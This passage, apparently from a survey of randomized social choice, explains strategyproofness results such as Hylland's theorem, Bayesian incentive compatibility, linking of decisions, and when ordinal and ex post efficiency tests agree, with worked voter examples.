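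Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, sides more with Gibbard. The uniform random dictatorship is the only anonymous strategyproof scheme that always elects a unanimous favourite, and in that sense it is the least random of the fair strategyproof schemes. But it leaves the result to chance whenever two voters disagree about the best alternative, and Lederer considers so much randomness unacceptable in many applications.

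Lederer then examines how far one can reduce the randomness by ruling out profitable lies for only some utility functions. Consider a scheme that elects an alternative for certain if all but at most k voters put it first, and otherwise uses the uniform random dictatorship. Write u(1), u(2) and u(m) for a voter's utility from her first, second and last choice. She never gains by lying under this scheme if

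u(1) − u(2) ≥ k(u(2) − u(m)).

The case k = 1 shows where the condition comes from. Suppose that 98 of 100 voters put a first, one puts c first, and the last voter ranks b first, a second and c last. If she votes honestly, a wins with probability 98%, and b and c with 1% each. If she votes for a instead, a wins for certain. She gives up a 1% chance of b to avoid a 1% chance of c. This benefits her only if she prefers b to a by less than she prefers a to c.

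Lederer proves that if voters are almost indifferent between their two favourites and an ex post efficient scheme gives them no reason to lie, the scheme cannot guarantee an alternative a probability much higher than its share of first choices. The uniform random dictatorship already guarantees that share, so little improvement is possible.

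## From 1979: ballots that report intensity, and efficiency before preferences are known

Rankings don't show how strongly voters feel. In 1980 Aanund Hylland proved, in a paper that remained unpublished, that letting voters report their utilities instead doesn't help an honest scheme elect a popular compromise if the scheme respects unanimous first choices.

### Hylland's theorem

Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, restate Hylland's theorem and give a new proof. Each voter reports a utility for every alternative, scaled so that her favourite has utility 1 and her last choice 0. Her favourite must be unique, but she may be indifferent between alternatives below it. If there are at least three alternatives, the only strategyproof and unanimous schemes are random dictatorships. Zeckhauser had also allowed ballots that report utilities, but he required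 cardinal efficiency, a much stronger condition than Hylland's unanimity.

In an extreme example from Dutta and colleagues, 1,000 voters all have different favourites but share the same second choice, which a random dictatorship never elects. If each voter values their favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.99 and everything else at 0, each expects 0.001 from the uniform random dictatorship but would get 0.99 if the second choice were elected. Voters can report these values on their ballots, but no strategyproof and unanimous scheme can use them.

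Gibbard's proof does not apply to ballots that report intensity, because changing a single reported utility could shift the probabilities of all the alternatives, not just two that are adjacent in the voter's ranking. Some strategyproof schemes do respond to intensity, such as Zeckhauser's for one voter, but that scheme violates unanimity because it always gives the voter's last choice some chance of being selected.

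### The argument for two voters

The main steps of the new proof need only two voters and three alternatives. Let voter 1's favourite be a and voter 2's favourite be b. Suppose voter 2 values a almost as much as b, and c clearly less. He can make a certain to win by naming it as his favourite, because the voters would then agree. An honest ballot must give him nearly as much utility, so c can have almost no chance. In the limit, as his value for a approaches his value for b, a and b share all the probability. Call a's share λ. It cannot depend on how voter 1 values b and c, because otherwise she would submit whichever ballot gave a the larger share. Further steps show that λ is the same for every pair of favourites and doesn't depend on which voter is nearly indifferent.

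Now suppose that c, the compromise, sometimes wins when the favourites are a and b. Under a strategyproof scheme, c's probability of winning cannot fall when a voter reports a higher utility for it, so we can assume that both voters value c just below their favourites. Let the probabilities of winning then be p(a), p(b) and p(c).

Consider another possible voter 1, who likes c best, a almost as much, and b least. If she is honest, she gets c with probability λ and b otherwise. If she pretends that a is her favourite and c a close second, she gets a or c with probability p(a) + p(c). Honesty therefore requires

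λ ≥ p(a) + p(c).

The same argument for voter 2 gives

1 − λ ≥ p(b) + p(c).

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≥ 1 + p(c), so the compromise has probability zero. The scheme elects a with probability λ and b with probability 1 − λ, as a random dictatorship would. Dutta and colleagues extend the result to more voters by induction, treating two voters with identical ballots as one.

John Hegeman of Stanford University noticed that the published proof swaps the order of two limits without justification in the step showing that it doesn't matter which voter is nearly indifferent. In an erratum, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) repaired half of the step but needed an extra assumption for the other half. One sufficient assumption is that an alternative never wins if every voter ranks it last. Every ex post efficient scheme satisfies this, since any voter's favourite Pareto dominates a shared last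 choice. The theorem does not depend on this proof. Börgers and Smith (2011), in *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules*, also cite Hylland's original proof and another by Shasikanta Nandeibam.

### Coarse utilities and tied favourites

The argument relies on voters who value their second choice at almost 1. Real people may not notice such a small difference between their first and second choices. In the working-paper version, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) therefore assume that utilities come in steps of size η, so a second choice is worth at most 1 − η.

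Random dictatorship then has competitors, such as the following rule for two voters and three alternatives. If the voters share a favourite, it wins. If their favourites differ, a coin toss decides between them, unless both voters rank the third alternative second and value it at 0.5 or more. In that case, the third alternative wins with a small probability 2d and each favourite wins with probability 0.5 − d.

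The size of d is limited because voters might disguise their favourite as a compromise. Suppose voter 1 values c at 1, a at 1 − η and b at 0, while voter 2 ranks b first, c second and a last, and values c at 0.5 or more. An honest ballot gives voter 1 a coin toss between c and b, worth 0.5. If she pretends that a is her favourite and c her second choice, she gets

(0.5 − d)(1 − η) + 2d.

This is at most 0.5 only if 2d ≤ η/(1 + η). The compromise can win with probability 1/5 when the steps are a quarter, and 1/9 when they are an eighth.

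The compromise's chance shrinks to zero as the steps do. Dutta and colleagues derive a more general result: for any sequence of strategyproof and unanimous schemes on ever finer grids, a single random dictatorship gives the limit of the schemes' lotteries at every set of utilities where those lotteries converge. The proof relies on their argument for Hylland's theorem, so it has the same gap. They could not determine how much probability such schemes can give to alternatives that are nobody's favourite, and suspected that few such schemes exist when there are four or more alternatives.

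Hylland's theorem also leaves room for reported utilities to matter, but only when some voter has several favourites. When every voter has a single favourite, a strategyproof and unanimous scheme must still coincide with a random dictatorship, because the theorem applies to those ballots on their own. For example, suppose voter 1 is the dictator in a serial dictatorship, but Zeckhauser's formula turns voter 2's utilities into a lottery whenever voter 1 is indifferent among all three alternatives. Neither voter can gain by lying, and an alternative that is both voters' only favourite still wins. But the scheme is not ex post efficient, because voter 2's last choice can win even when voter 1 would be equally happy with voter 2's first choice.

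### Judging a rule before anyone has preferences

In a February 1979 working paper, published in 1986, Postlewaite and Schmeidler evaluated rules as of the time before voters know their preferences. They assumed a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible combination of the voters' rankings.

Each voter compares rules by stochastic dominance, looking at her chances of getting her first choice, at least her second choice, and so on. These chances are now calculated before preferences are known, so they combine uncertainty about everyone's preferences with the randomness of the rule itself. By this ordinal test, a rule is ex ante efficient if no other rule is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one.

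Postlewaite and Schmeidler conclude that no rule can be both ex ante efficient and straightforward. They call a rule straightforward if it gives voters no reason to lie, which they also define by stochastic dominance. If rankings are strict, a dictatorship meets both conditions, as it met Gibbard's, so the result can only concern rules without a dictator.

An example with two voters shows why random dictatorship fails this test even though it passes the ordinal test for each set of ballots. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, voter 1 ranks a, b, c and voter 2 ranks b, c, a. In the other, their rankings are swapped. Uniform random dictatorship gives each voter her first choice with probability 1/2, her second with probability 1/4 and her last with probability 1/4. Electing b in both situations gives each voter her first choice with probability 1/2 and her second with probability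 1/2. Each voter is better off because she accepts the other's favourite when it is her second choice and gets her own when the other's favourite is her last choice.

A rule with this effect elects the favourite that the other voter ranks second, and tosses a coin between the two favourites if both or neither qualify. It also beats random dictatorship if all pairs of rankings are equally likely. But it gives voters a reason to lie. In the first situation, voter 1 can claim to rank a, c, b. Each voter's favourite is then last on the other's ballot, so the rule tosses a coin between a and b instead of electing b for certain. Voter 1 now has an even chance of her first or second choice, which is better than her second for certain whatever her utilities are.

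Postlewaite and Schmeidler extended their impossibility result to voters who compare rules by expected utility. Researchers later studied whether a weaker standard of honesty would avoid the impossibility in this cardinal setting.

### Honesty as a best reply on average

A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty is best for each voter on average, given her beliefs about the others' preferences and assuming that they are honest too. Unlike strategyproofness, this condition allows a voter to gain by lying when the others cast certain ballots, as long as she cannot tell in advance that they will.

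Börgers and Postl applied this weaker standard to their couple choosing a restaurant. Each partner privately values the compromise at a number, t₁ or t₂, on a scale where the other's favourite is worth 0 and their own is worth 1. The two numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution. They proved that no rule can pass the cardinal test before preferences are known and also give both partners a reason to report their numbers honestly.

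An efficient rule that gives partner 1 more weight chooses either the compromise or partner 1's favourite, never partner 2's. Partner 2 therefore has nothing to lose by claiming to love the compromise.

Equal weights give the rule more freedom, because it can use the choice between the two favourites to reward honesty. To get a higher chance of the compromise, partner 1 must accept a lower chance of her favourite. Suppose she gets her favourite with probability 1 − t₂ whenever t₁ + t₂ is less than 1. She then prefers the compromise, worth t₁ to her, exactly when t₁ + t₂ exceeds 1, which is also when the compromise is efficient. Partner 2 would likewise need to get his favourite with probability 1 − t₁. But if both value the compromise at 0.3, these probabilities add up to 1.4. Börgers and Postl show that every honest and efficient rule would have to provide the same chances on average. With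 uniformly distributed values, the probabilities of the three restaurants would add up to 7/6 on average, which is impossible.

The best honest rule nevertheless comes very close to efficiency. In the uniform case, Börgers and Postl calculated numerically that it loses about 0.015% of the efficient rule's welfare. It differs mainly in not choosing the compromise when one partner values it at less than about 0.08. They repeated the calculation for 100 distributions with equal weights, and the loss was always below 0.025%. Random dictatorship, here a coin toss between the two favourites, loses one seventh (about 14%) of the efficient welfare in the uniform case, so relaxing the standard of honesty recovers nearly all of that loss. The impossibility theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much welfare this couple loses by requiring honesty.

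This gain depends on knowing the distribution of the partners' values, but people often adopt voting rules long before they know who will use them and for what. Börgers and Smith therefore looked for rules that do well whatever two voters believe about each other. They found that some rules improve on random dictatorship, unless one voter is certain to be the dictator. Under such a rule, each voter always expects at least as much utility as under random dictatorship, and sometimes more. But these expectations rest on the voters' own beliefs, which may be wrong or contradict each other. Judged by both voters' actual utilities, no rule does at least as well as random dictatorship in every case and better in some, even if one counts only the sum of the two utilities.

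### Why voters exaggerate

The couple's utilities always run from 0 to 1, so the partners can misstate only their value for the compromise. A broader problem arises when some voters care more about the whole decision than others. Doubling all of a voter's utilities doesn't change how she ranks lotteries, but a rule that maximizes the sum of utilities must then give her twice the influence. A voter who cares little can gain by reporting the larger numbers.

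Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues built a general theory on this observation in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (2016; journal version 2020). If a strategyproof scheme responds continuously to reported utilities as long as the ranking stays the same, it must ignore any rescaling of a voter's utilities. For Bayesian incentive compatibility, the same holds for the average lottery a voter can expect. It follows that no rule that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, except a dictatorship, is Bayesian incentive compatible if a voter's beliefs about the others do not depend on her own preferences.

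Ehlers and colleagues also proved that a scheme can depend only on voters' rankings if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that one standard for a "small" change applies to all ballots. For example, one voter who cares very little might report utilities of 0.001, 0.0009 and 0, and another might report 0.001, 0.0001 and 0. Their ballots are almost identical, so the scheme must treat them almost alike. Since rescaling a ballot has no effect, the scheme must also treat a ballot of 1, 0.9 and 0 almost like one of 1, 0.1 and 0. Repeating the argument with ever smaller utilities shows that it must treat these two ballots exactly alike.

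This argument does not apply when all ballots run from 0 to 1, as in Hylland's theorem, because there are then no tiny ballots to compare. Ehlers and colleagues themselves give a scheme for one voter, similar to Zeckhauser's, that uses intensity and gives her no incentive to lie. *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) describes uniform continuity as a strong property and notes that, when outcomes are lotteries, it is not obvious that incentives force a rule to ignore intensity. On the 0-to-1 scale, strategyproofness alone does not force a scheme to ignore intensity, but by Hylland's theorem, strategyproofness and unanimity together do.

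Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, removed the restriction on beliefs. Their theorem covers two or more voters and two or more alternatives. Each voter's utility for each alternative is a random number between 0 and 1. These numbers may be correlated in any way, provided that their joint distribution has a density and every range of combinations is possible. Under these conditions, dictatorships are the only rules that are both Bayesian incentive compatible and efficient, by the cardinal test, before preferences are known.

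The proof has three steps:

1. An efficient rule maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. Groups can randomize between rules, so the combinations of expected utilities they can achieve form a convex set. Any efficient combination lies on the boundary of this set, where it maximizes some weighted sum. To maximize the sum on average, the rule must maximize it for practically every set of utilities that can arise.
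2. Some voter gains by exaggerating. Let the weights add up to 1. Without a dictator, at least two voters have positive weight, so at least one of them has a weight of no more than one half. She should report 1 for her best alternative and 0 for her worst.
3. Only dictatorship remains. The dictator's favourite always wins when she is honest, and nobody else's report matters.

Exaggeration never hurts the voter in the second step, because raising her report for her best alternative can change the winner only to that alternative, and lowering her report for her worst can only stop the worst from winning. Sometimes exaggeration helps her. Suppose all voters have equal weight, she values a at 0.8 and b at 0.3, and the others' reports total 0.5 for a and 1.2 for b. If she reports honestly, b wins by 1.5 to 1.3. If she reports 1 and 0, a wins by 1.5 to 1.2. A voter with more than half of the total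 weight may already be certain to get her way, and then exaggeration doesn't help her. If she has half or less, the others can always outweigh her, and there is some chance that the contest is close enough for exaggeration to change the winner.

The theorem doesn't cover the restaurant problem, because it assumes that every combination of utilities is possible, whereas the couple's utilities for their first and last choices are fixed. Kikuchi and Koriyama leave open how much welfare would be lost under the best rule that gives voters no reason to lie. Their rules give voters no reason to abstain, since a voter's report can only move the choice towards alternatives she prefers, but they do give voters a reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel.

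### Two alternatives

Unlike Hylland's theorem, Kikuchi and Koriyama's applies even when there are only two alternatives. With two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof and ex post efficient, but it ignores intensity, so a slim majority that hardly cares can defeat a minority that cares a great deal. A rule that sometimes let the minority win could raise everyone's expected utility, calculated before they know which side they will be on.

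With two alternatives, such a rule gives voters no reason to report their intensities honestly. A voter who prefers a wants the highest possible chance of a, whether she cares a little or a lot. If there were a third alternative, she could show how much she values her favourite by giving up some chance of it, or refusing to, for a better chance of a compromise. With only two, if nobody has more than half of the weight, every voter's best strategy is to report 1 for the option she prefers and 0 for the other. A rule meant to add up utilities then becomes a weighted majority vote, in which each voter has a fixed number of votes.

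Kikuchi and Koriyama relate this to earlier results on the best rules among those that give voters an incentive to report honestly. Azrieli and Kim showed in 2014 that, with two alternatives and independent preferences, the efficient rules among the Bayesian incentive compatible ones are weighted majority rules. Schmitz and Tröger had found in 2012 that, in the symmetric case, simple majority rule is best if preferences are independent, but other rules can do better if preferences are correlated. Intensity becomes useful again with more than two alternatives, for which Kim constructed a Bayesian incentive compatible rule in 2017 that uses utilities and achieves higher total utility than any rule based on rankings.

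### Linking many decisions

A group that makes many decisions can let its members trade one off against another. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007), Jackson and Sonnenschein showed that if a group combines enough similar decisions, it gives up almost no efficiency to keep its members honest.

Jackson and Sonnenschein's simplest example has two voters and two alternatives, a and b. A voter's preference for b over a is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the efficient rule picks the alternative with the higher total. For a single decision, a voter whose true number is 1 would always report 2. They say the best a fair rule can do, if voters are to report honestly, is to take a vote and toss a coin if there is a tie. But if the voters face two decisions at once, each can say which matters more to her.

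With more decisions, each voter gets a budget that requires her to report each of the four numbers for exactly a quarter of the decisions. The efficient rule treats her reports as true. Suppose she has a 1 on one decision and a 2 on another. If the other voter's reports follow the expected frequencies, a report of 2 wins with probability 7/8 and a report of 1 with probability 5/8. Reporting honestly gives her 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8, or 2.375, while swapping the two reports gives her only 2.125, so she does better by using the strong report where she cares more.

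The same idea works for any rule that is efficient by the cardinal test before preferences are known. A voter who rearranges her reports doesn't change how often she makes each one, so the others' expected utilities stay the same. If rearranging them helped her, the group could have improved the original rule for her without hurting anyone else, and the rule would not have been efficient. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that, as the number of decisions grows, the voters' expected utility per decision in every equilibrium approaches what the efficient rule would give them with honest reports. Coalitions can gain almost nothing by coordinating their lies. With three or more voters, the mechanism does this by checking whether a group's reports depart too far from the expected pattern and replacing suspicious ones with random reports.

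Voters must still lie on some decisions, because their true preferences rarely match the budget's expected frequencies exactly. The share of decisions affected falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions, so cutting the share to a tenth takes a hundred times as many decisions. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound on the number of lies in the original paper. The corrected bound is looser but still implies that the share of lies vanishes as the number of decisions grows, and the main theorem stands.

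This result is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which rule out full efficiency for a single decision, because linking achieves approximate efficiency over many decisions. It depends on strong assumptions. The designer must know how often each voter has each kind of preference. Preferences must be independent between voters and from one decision to the next, and utilities must add up across decisions. If the decisions come one after another, voters must be patient. A committee that votes on dozens of similar proposals might roughly satisfy these conditions, but a country choosing a president once every few years would not.

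## From 2001: when the two tests agree and when they part

Economists came to judge lotteries by stochastic dominance because of the random assignment problem, in which each of n people must receive one of n objects, such as rooms in a university residence. A common method is random serial dictatorship, which here puts the people in a random order and lets each take her favourite remaining object. Zhou showed in 1990 that this method can fail the cardinal test, but a housing office sees only rankings, and researchers usually settled for ex post efficiency. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, trace the change of standard to Bogomolnaia and Moulin, who found rankings for which everyone prefers another random assignment to the one this method produces, whatever their utilities.

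*Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship* (Manea 2009) gives a simplified version of their example. Persons 1 and 2 rank four rooms w, x, y, z, and persons 3 and 4 rank them x, w, y, z. With probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, person 2 comes first and person 1 second, so person 2 takes w and person 1 has to take x. Likewise, person 3 gets w with probability 1/12. Each person has a 5/12 chance of her favourite room, a 1/12 chance of her second choice and a 1/4 chance of each of the other two.

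Before the draw, person 1 would trade her 1/12 chance of x for person 3's 1/12 chance of w, and persons 2 and 4 could make the same trade. Everyone would then have a 1/2 chance of her favourite and no chance of her second choice. After the draw, this trade is impossible, because whenever person 1 holds x, person 2 holds w and the other two have only y and z to offer.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin turned this into a general criterion for strict rankings. An arrow goes from one object to another if someone who has a chance of getting the first prefers the second. The random assignment is ordinally efficient exactly when the arrows form no cycle. In the example, there is a cycle because person 1's preferences give an arrow from x to w and person 3's give one from w to x.

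Voters cannot trade in this way, since they all get the same alternative. But random assignment is a special case of voting with ties, in which each complete assignment is an alternative and each person is indifferent among all the assignments that give her the same object. Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013), in *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, note that Bogomolnaia and Moulin's example becomes a vote over 24 alternatives. A theorem about voting with ties therefore covers assignment too, but one about assignment may have little bearing on ordinary elections.

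### Efficient for some utilities

Bogomolnaia and Moulin also made a conjecture that connects the ordinal test with the sum of utilities. McLennan (2002), in *Ordinal efficiency and the polyhedral separating hyperplane theorem*, proved it for random assignment, and Manea (2008), in *A constructive proof of the ordinal efficiency welfare theorem*, found a shorter proof. Carroll (2010), in *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences*, extended it to every finite set of alternatives, with or without ties:

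A lottery is ordinally efficient if and only if one can give each voter a utility function that fits her ranking so that every alternative with positive probability has the highest total utility.

In the four-voter example, the rankings are a, c, b, d; b, d, a, c; a, d, b, c; and b, c, a, d. If each voter has utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for her first to last choices, the totals are 8 each for a and b and 4 each for c and d, so every lottery over a and b is ordinally efficient. No utilities consistent with these rankings can make c and d both have the highest total. Each voter ranks a and b first and third, in some order, so her utilities for them always add up to more than her utilities for c and d. The combined total for a and b is therefore higher than that for c and d, which means at least one of a and b must beat at least one of c and d.

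The theorem also relates the ordinal test to the cardinal one, because a lottery that maximizes total expected utility for a given set of utilities is cardinally efficient for that set. A lottery is therefore ordinally efficient if it passes the cardinal test for at least one set of utilities that fits the ballots, whereas Gibbard required a scheme's lottery to pass for every such set. Zeckhauser's even draw between a and b, with c as the compromise, is ordinally efficient because both voters might value c at only 0.10.

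Carroll imagines a planner who knows the rankings but not the utilities. If a lottery fails the ordinal test, she can replace it with one that is certain to be better. If it passes, it may be the best she can do, since it is efficient for some utilities that she cannot rule out. His theorem also covers other kinds of partial knowledge, such as knowing only each voter's top few choices or having seen voters choose between particular lotteries.

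However, the utility functions that the planner considers possible for a voter must form a convex set, so that any average of two possible functions is also possible. To see why, suppose there is only one voter, and the planner knows that she prefers one of a and b to the other, but not which. No lottery is certain to be better for her than an even draw, but whichever alternative she prefers, the even draw is not her best lottery.

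### The proof by duality

One direction has a short proof. Suppose some utilities that fit the rankings give every possible winner under a lottery p the highest total utility. Then no lottery stochastically dominates p, because a dominating lottery would have a higher expected total utility than p, and p's is already the maximum.

For the other direction, Echenique and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, a standard tool of linear programming. If a system of linear equations and inequalities has no solution, one can always multiply its lines by suitable weights and add them up to get a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. Take an ordinally efficient lottery p and look for utilities that satisfy three conditions:

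- uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) ≥ 1 whenever voter i prefers x to y.
- uᵢ(x) = uᵢ(y) whenever voter i is indifferent between x and y.
- The total utility of x is 0 if x can win under p, and at most 0 otherwise.

Any solution proves the theorem. Suppose there is none, so that some set of weights produces a contradiction. We can read the weight on voter i's line for x and y as an amount of probability that moves from y up to x. Let α(x) be the net amount that x gains from voter i's moves. The unknown utilities must cancel out of the sum, and the lines about total utility give every voter's utility for x the same weight, so α(x) is the same for every voter.

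So there is a single change α to the lottery that, for every voter, can be broken into shifts of probability to alternatives she likes at least as much. For at least one voter, some of these shifts are to alternatives she strictly prefers. The weights also ensure that only alternatives with positive probability under p lose probability. Adding a small enough multiple of α to p therefore gives a valid lottery that stochastically dominates p. This contradicts the ordinal efficiency of p, so the utilities must exist.

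### Only the possible winners matter

Under the theorem, whether a lottery is ordinally efficient depends on which alternatives can win, not on how likely each is to win. If a lottery is ordinally efficient, the same utilities show that every other lottery over all or some of those alternatives is too.

For the four voters, an even draw between c and d fails the test, and so does a lottery with 99% for c and 1% for d. In the second case, the loss to the voters is very small. The group can improve on the lottery by moving one percentage point from c and one from d to a and b, but it can't improve further in this way because d then has no probability left.

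The lotteries over four alternatives form a tetrahedron with an alternative at each corner. Let the voters who rank c second have utilities of 7, 6, 1 and 0, while the other two keep 3, 2, 1 and 0. Then a, b and c each total 12, and d totals 4, so every lottery on the triangle abc is ordinally efficient. By symmetry, so is every lottery on the triangle abd. The efficient set consists of these two faces, which meet along the edge between a and b. Every other lottery gives both c and d positive probability and is inefficient.

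This set is not convex, because it contains the corners c and d but not the point halfway between them. Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015) prove in *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions* that the ordinally efficient set is always a connected union of faces. They also observe that the ex post efficient lotteries are exactly the mixtures of ordinally efficient ones, since choosing any Pareto optimal alternative for certain is ordinally efficient. A coin toss between two ordinally efficient lotteries is therefore ex post efficient, but it may not be ordinally efficient. Random serial dictatorship with ties has this problem, because the result for each fixed order of the voters is ordinally efficient but the average over all orders may not be.

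If voters judge lotteries by pairwise comparison, a lottery's efficiency does depend on the size of its probabilities. In an example by the same researchers, an even draw between b and c is inefficient by this standard, but a lottery that gives b probability 1/4 and c probability 3/4 is efficient.

### Checking a set of ballots

For which ballots do the ex post and ordinal tests agree on every lottery? Echenique and colleagues give several equivalent answers. The tests agree exactly when any one of these conditions holds:

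- Every mixture of ordinally efficient lotteries is ordinally efficient.
- The uniform lottery over all Pareto optimal alternatives is ordinally efficient.
- Some utilities that fit the rankings give all Pareto optimal alternatives the same total.
- No shift of probability among the Pareto optimal alternatives helps one voter and hurts none, by stochastic dominance.

Only the uniform lottery needs to be tested for ex ante efficiency, because it gives every Pareto optimal alternative a positive probability. If it is ex ante efficient, so is every other lottery over some or all of these alternatives.

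The last condition leads to a practical test. Let α(x) be the change in the probability of x. The changes must add up to zero, and for every voter i and every Pareto optimal alternative x they must satisfy

Σ α(y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the alternatives y that voter i prefers to x. At least one of these sums must be positive. For the four voters, α is +1 for a and b and −1 for c and d. Going down each ranking, the running total is 1, 0, 1, 0, so the shift helps everybody. (The numbers give only the proportions of the shift, which the group can scale down to fit the lottery it starts from.)

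A computer can first find the Pareto optimal alternatives by comparing every pair. Each sum corresponds to a voter and a Pareto optimal alternative. The computer takes the sums one at a time, requires the chosen sum to be at least 1, and looks for a solution by linear programming. If none of the sums gives a solution, no such shift exists and the tests agree. The number of linear programs is at most the number of voters times the number of Pareto optimal alternatives, so the procedure takes polynomial time. Aziz and colleagues show that for any inefficient lottery, an ordinally efficient one that dominates it can also be found in polynomial time.

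Ex post efficiency is a weaker test than ordinal efficiency, and in voting it is easier to check, but in random assignment it is harder. A random assignment is usually described by a table of each person's chance of getting each object. The same table can come from several lotteries over complete assignments, and it counts as ex post efficient if at least one of them uses only Pareto optimal assignments. Aziz, Mackenzie and colleagues (2014) prove in *Structure and complexity of ex post efficient random assignments* that deciding whether such a lottery exists is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The ordinal test for the same table takes polynomial time.

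No computation is needed when every Pareto optimal alternative is some voter's unique first choice. The two tests then agree, because every lottery over voters' unique first choices is ordinally efficient.

### How small a group must be

The tests also agree, whatever the ballots, if there are few enough voters or alternatives. Echenique and colleagues credit the exact limits to Aziz, Brandl and colleagues (2018), in *On the tradeoff between efficiency and strategyproofness*. Agreement is guaranteed in three cases, with or without ties:

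1. There are at most three Pareto optimal alternatives.
2. There are at most two voters.
3. There are three voters and at most five Pareto optimal alternatives.

Echenique and colleagues prove each case by supposing that a beneficial shift α exists and looking at the alternatives that gain or lose probability.

With at most three alternatives, either only one loses probability or only one gains it. Suppose only b loses. No voter can rank an alternative that gains below b, because her chance of getting b or better would then fall. So every voter finds the alternatives that gain at least as good as b. At least one voter strictly prefers one of them, which therefore Pareto dominates b, contradicting the assumption that b is Pareto optimal. If only one alternative gains, the same argument with the rankings reversed shows that it Pareto dominates one that loses, which is again a contradiction.

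Two voters must rank the Pareto optimal alternatives in exactly opposite orders, because if both preferred x to y, y would not be Pareto optimal. Moving probability up one voter's ranking therefore moves it down the other's.

With three voters and at most five alternatives, either at most two lose or at most two gain. Suppose two lose. Each voter must have at least one of them at the bottom, since otherwise the shift would raise her chance of a last choice. With three voters and two losers, one of the losers, say b, is at the bottom for two voters. To be Pareto optimal, b must then be the third voter's only favourite, if we leave out alternatives between which everyone is indifferent. But b loses probability, so the third voter's chance of her favourite falls. The case with two gainers follows by turning the rankings upside down again.

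These limits are tight. Four voters and four alternatives are enough for the tests to differ, as the running example shows. With three voters, six alternatives are enough:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, x, b, y, c, z |
| 2 | b, z, c, x, a, y |
| 3 | c, y, a, z, b, x |

All six alternatives are Pareto optimal, but every voter is better off with an even draw among a, b and c than with one among x, y and z. For any larger number of voters or Pareto optimal alternatives, the tests also differ on some ballots, though not necessarily on most.

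### Alternatives on a line

In some elections the alternatives have a natural order, such as tax rates or the temperature of a shared office. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has an ideal point in this order and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it on either side. Echenique and colleagues prove that the ex post and ordinal tests always agree when preferences are single-peaked, for any number of voters and alternatives.

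The proof depends on the two voters with the most extreme ideal points. The Pareto optimal alternatives are those from the leftmost ideal point to the rightmost, because every voter prefers the leftmost ideal point to anything left of it, and likewise on the right. Within this range, the leftmost voter ranks the alternatives from left to right and the rightmost voter ranks them in the opposite order, so, as in a group of two, no shift of probability among them can help one of these voters without hurting the other.

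If one group wants 18 degrees and another wants 24, a coin toss between the two temperatures is thus ordinally efficient. It may still fail the cardinal test, as the even draw in Zeckhauser's example does when both voters value c at 0.9. Those voters' preferences are single-peaked, with c in the middle, so single-peakedness removes only the waste detectable from rankings.

### Envelopes and running totals

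For rankings without ties, Echenique and colleagues describe every case where the tests differ. They borrow from Joseph Bertrand's ballot problem: if two candidates have the same number of votes and the ballots are counted in random order, how likely is it that candidate A never falls behind candidate B?

Let each alternative be an envelope that contains one or more slips, all for A or all for B, with equally many slips for A and B overall. A voter's ranking is the order in which she opens the envelopes. The rankings form a ballot-counting profile if two things are true:

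- A never falls behind B in any voter's count.
- For any two envelopes, some voter opens the first before the second, and another voter does the opposite.

The ex post and ordinal tests differ on a set of strict rankings exactly when the rankings, restricted to some of the Pareto optimal alternatives, form a ballot-counting profile. The envelopes for A are the alternatives that should gain probability, the envelopes for B are those that should lose it, and the number of slips shows how much. If A never falls behind, then for every k, no voter becomes less likely to get one of her top k alternatives. The condition on pairs of envelopes makes every alternative Pareto optimal.

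In the example with four voters, a and b each hold one slip for A, and c and d each hold one for B. Every voter opens the slips in the order A, B, A, B.

Some cases need envelopes with different numbers of slips. Echenique and colleagues construct one with twelve voters, four envelopes that each hold one slip for A, and two that each hold two slips for B. Every voter opens them in the order A, A, B, A, A, B, so A's lead is 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0. An even draw between the two B alternatives is ex post efficient, but all twelve voters would do better with an even draw among the other four. With m Pareto optimal alternatives, no envelope needs more than m^(m/2) slips, so one could search for such a profile by brute force, although linear programming is much faster.

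### Five voters who only approve or disapprove

Ties make the gap more serious, because random serial dictatorship can then produce a lottery that passes the ex post test but fails the ex ante one. Suppose that each voter approves some alternatives and not others, and is indifferent within each group. Echenique and colleagues attribute to Duddy the result that the two tests always agree on such ballots if there are at most four voters. They give an example with five voters, who approve {a, c}, {b, d}, {a, d}, {a} and {b, c}. No alternative's supporters are a subset of another's, so all four are Pareto optimal.

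The table below shows how random serial dictatorship works for these ballots. The first voter keeps only the alternatives she approves. If two remain, the next voter who approves just one of them decides.

| First voter | Alternatives left | Who can decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c | 3 and 4 for a; 5 for c | a 2/3, c 1/3 |
| 2 | b, d | 5 for b; 3 for d | b 1/2, d 1/2 |
| 3 | a, d | 1 and 4 for a; 2 for d | a 2/3, d 1/3 |
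| 4 | a | nobody | a 1 |
| 5 | b, c | 2 for b; 1 for c | b 1/2, c 1/2 |

Each voter comes first with probability 1/5. Averaging the five rows gives 7/15 for a, 1/5 for b, 1/6 for c and 1/6 for d.

Moving all of c's probability to a and all of d's to b gives 19/30 for a and 11/30 for b. The probability of getting an approved alternative stays at 19/30 for voters 1 and 3 and at 11/30 for voters 2 and 5. For voter 4, who approves only a, it rises from 14/30 to 19/30.

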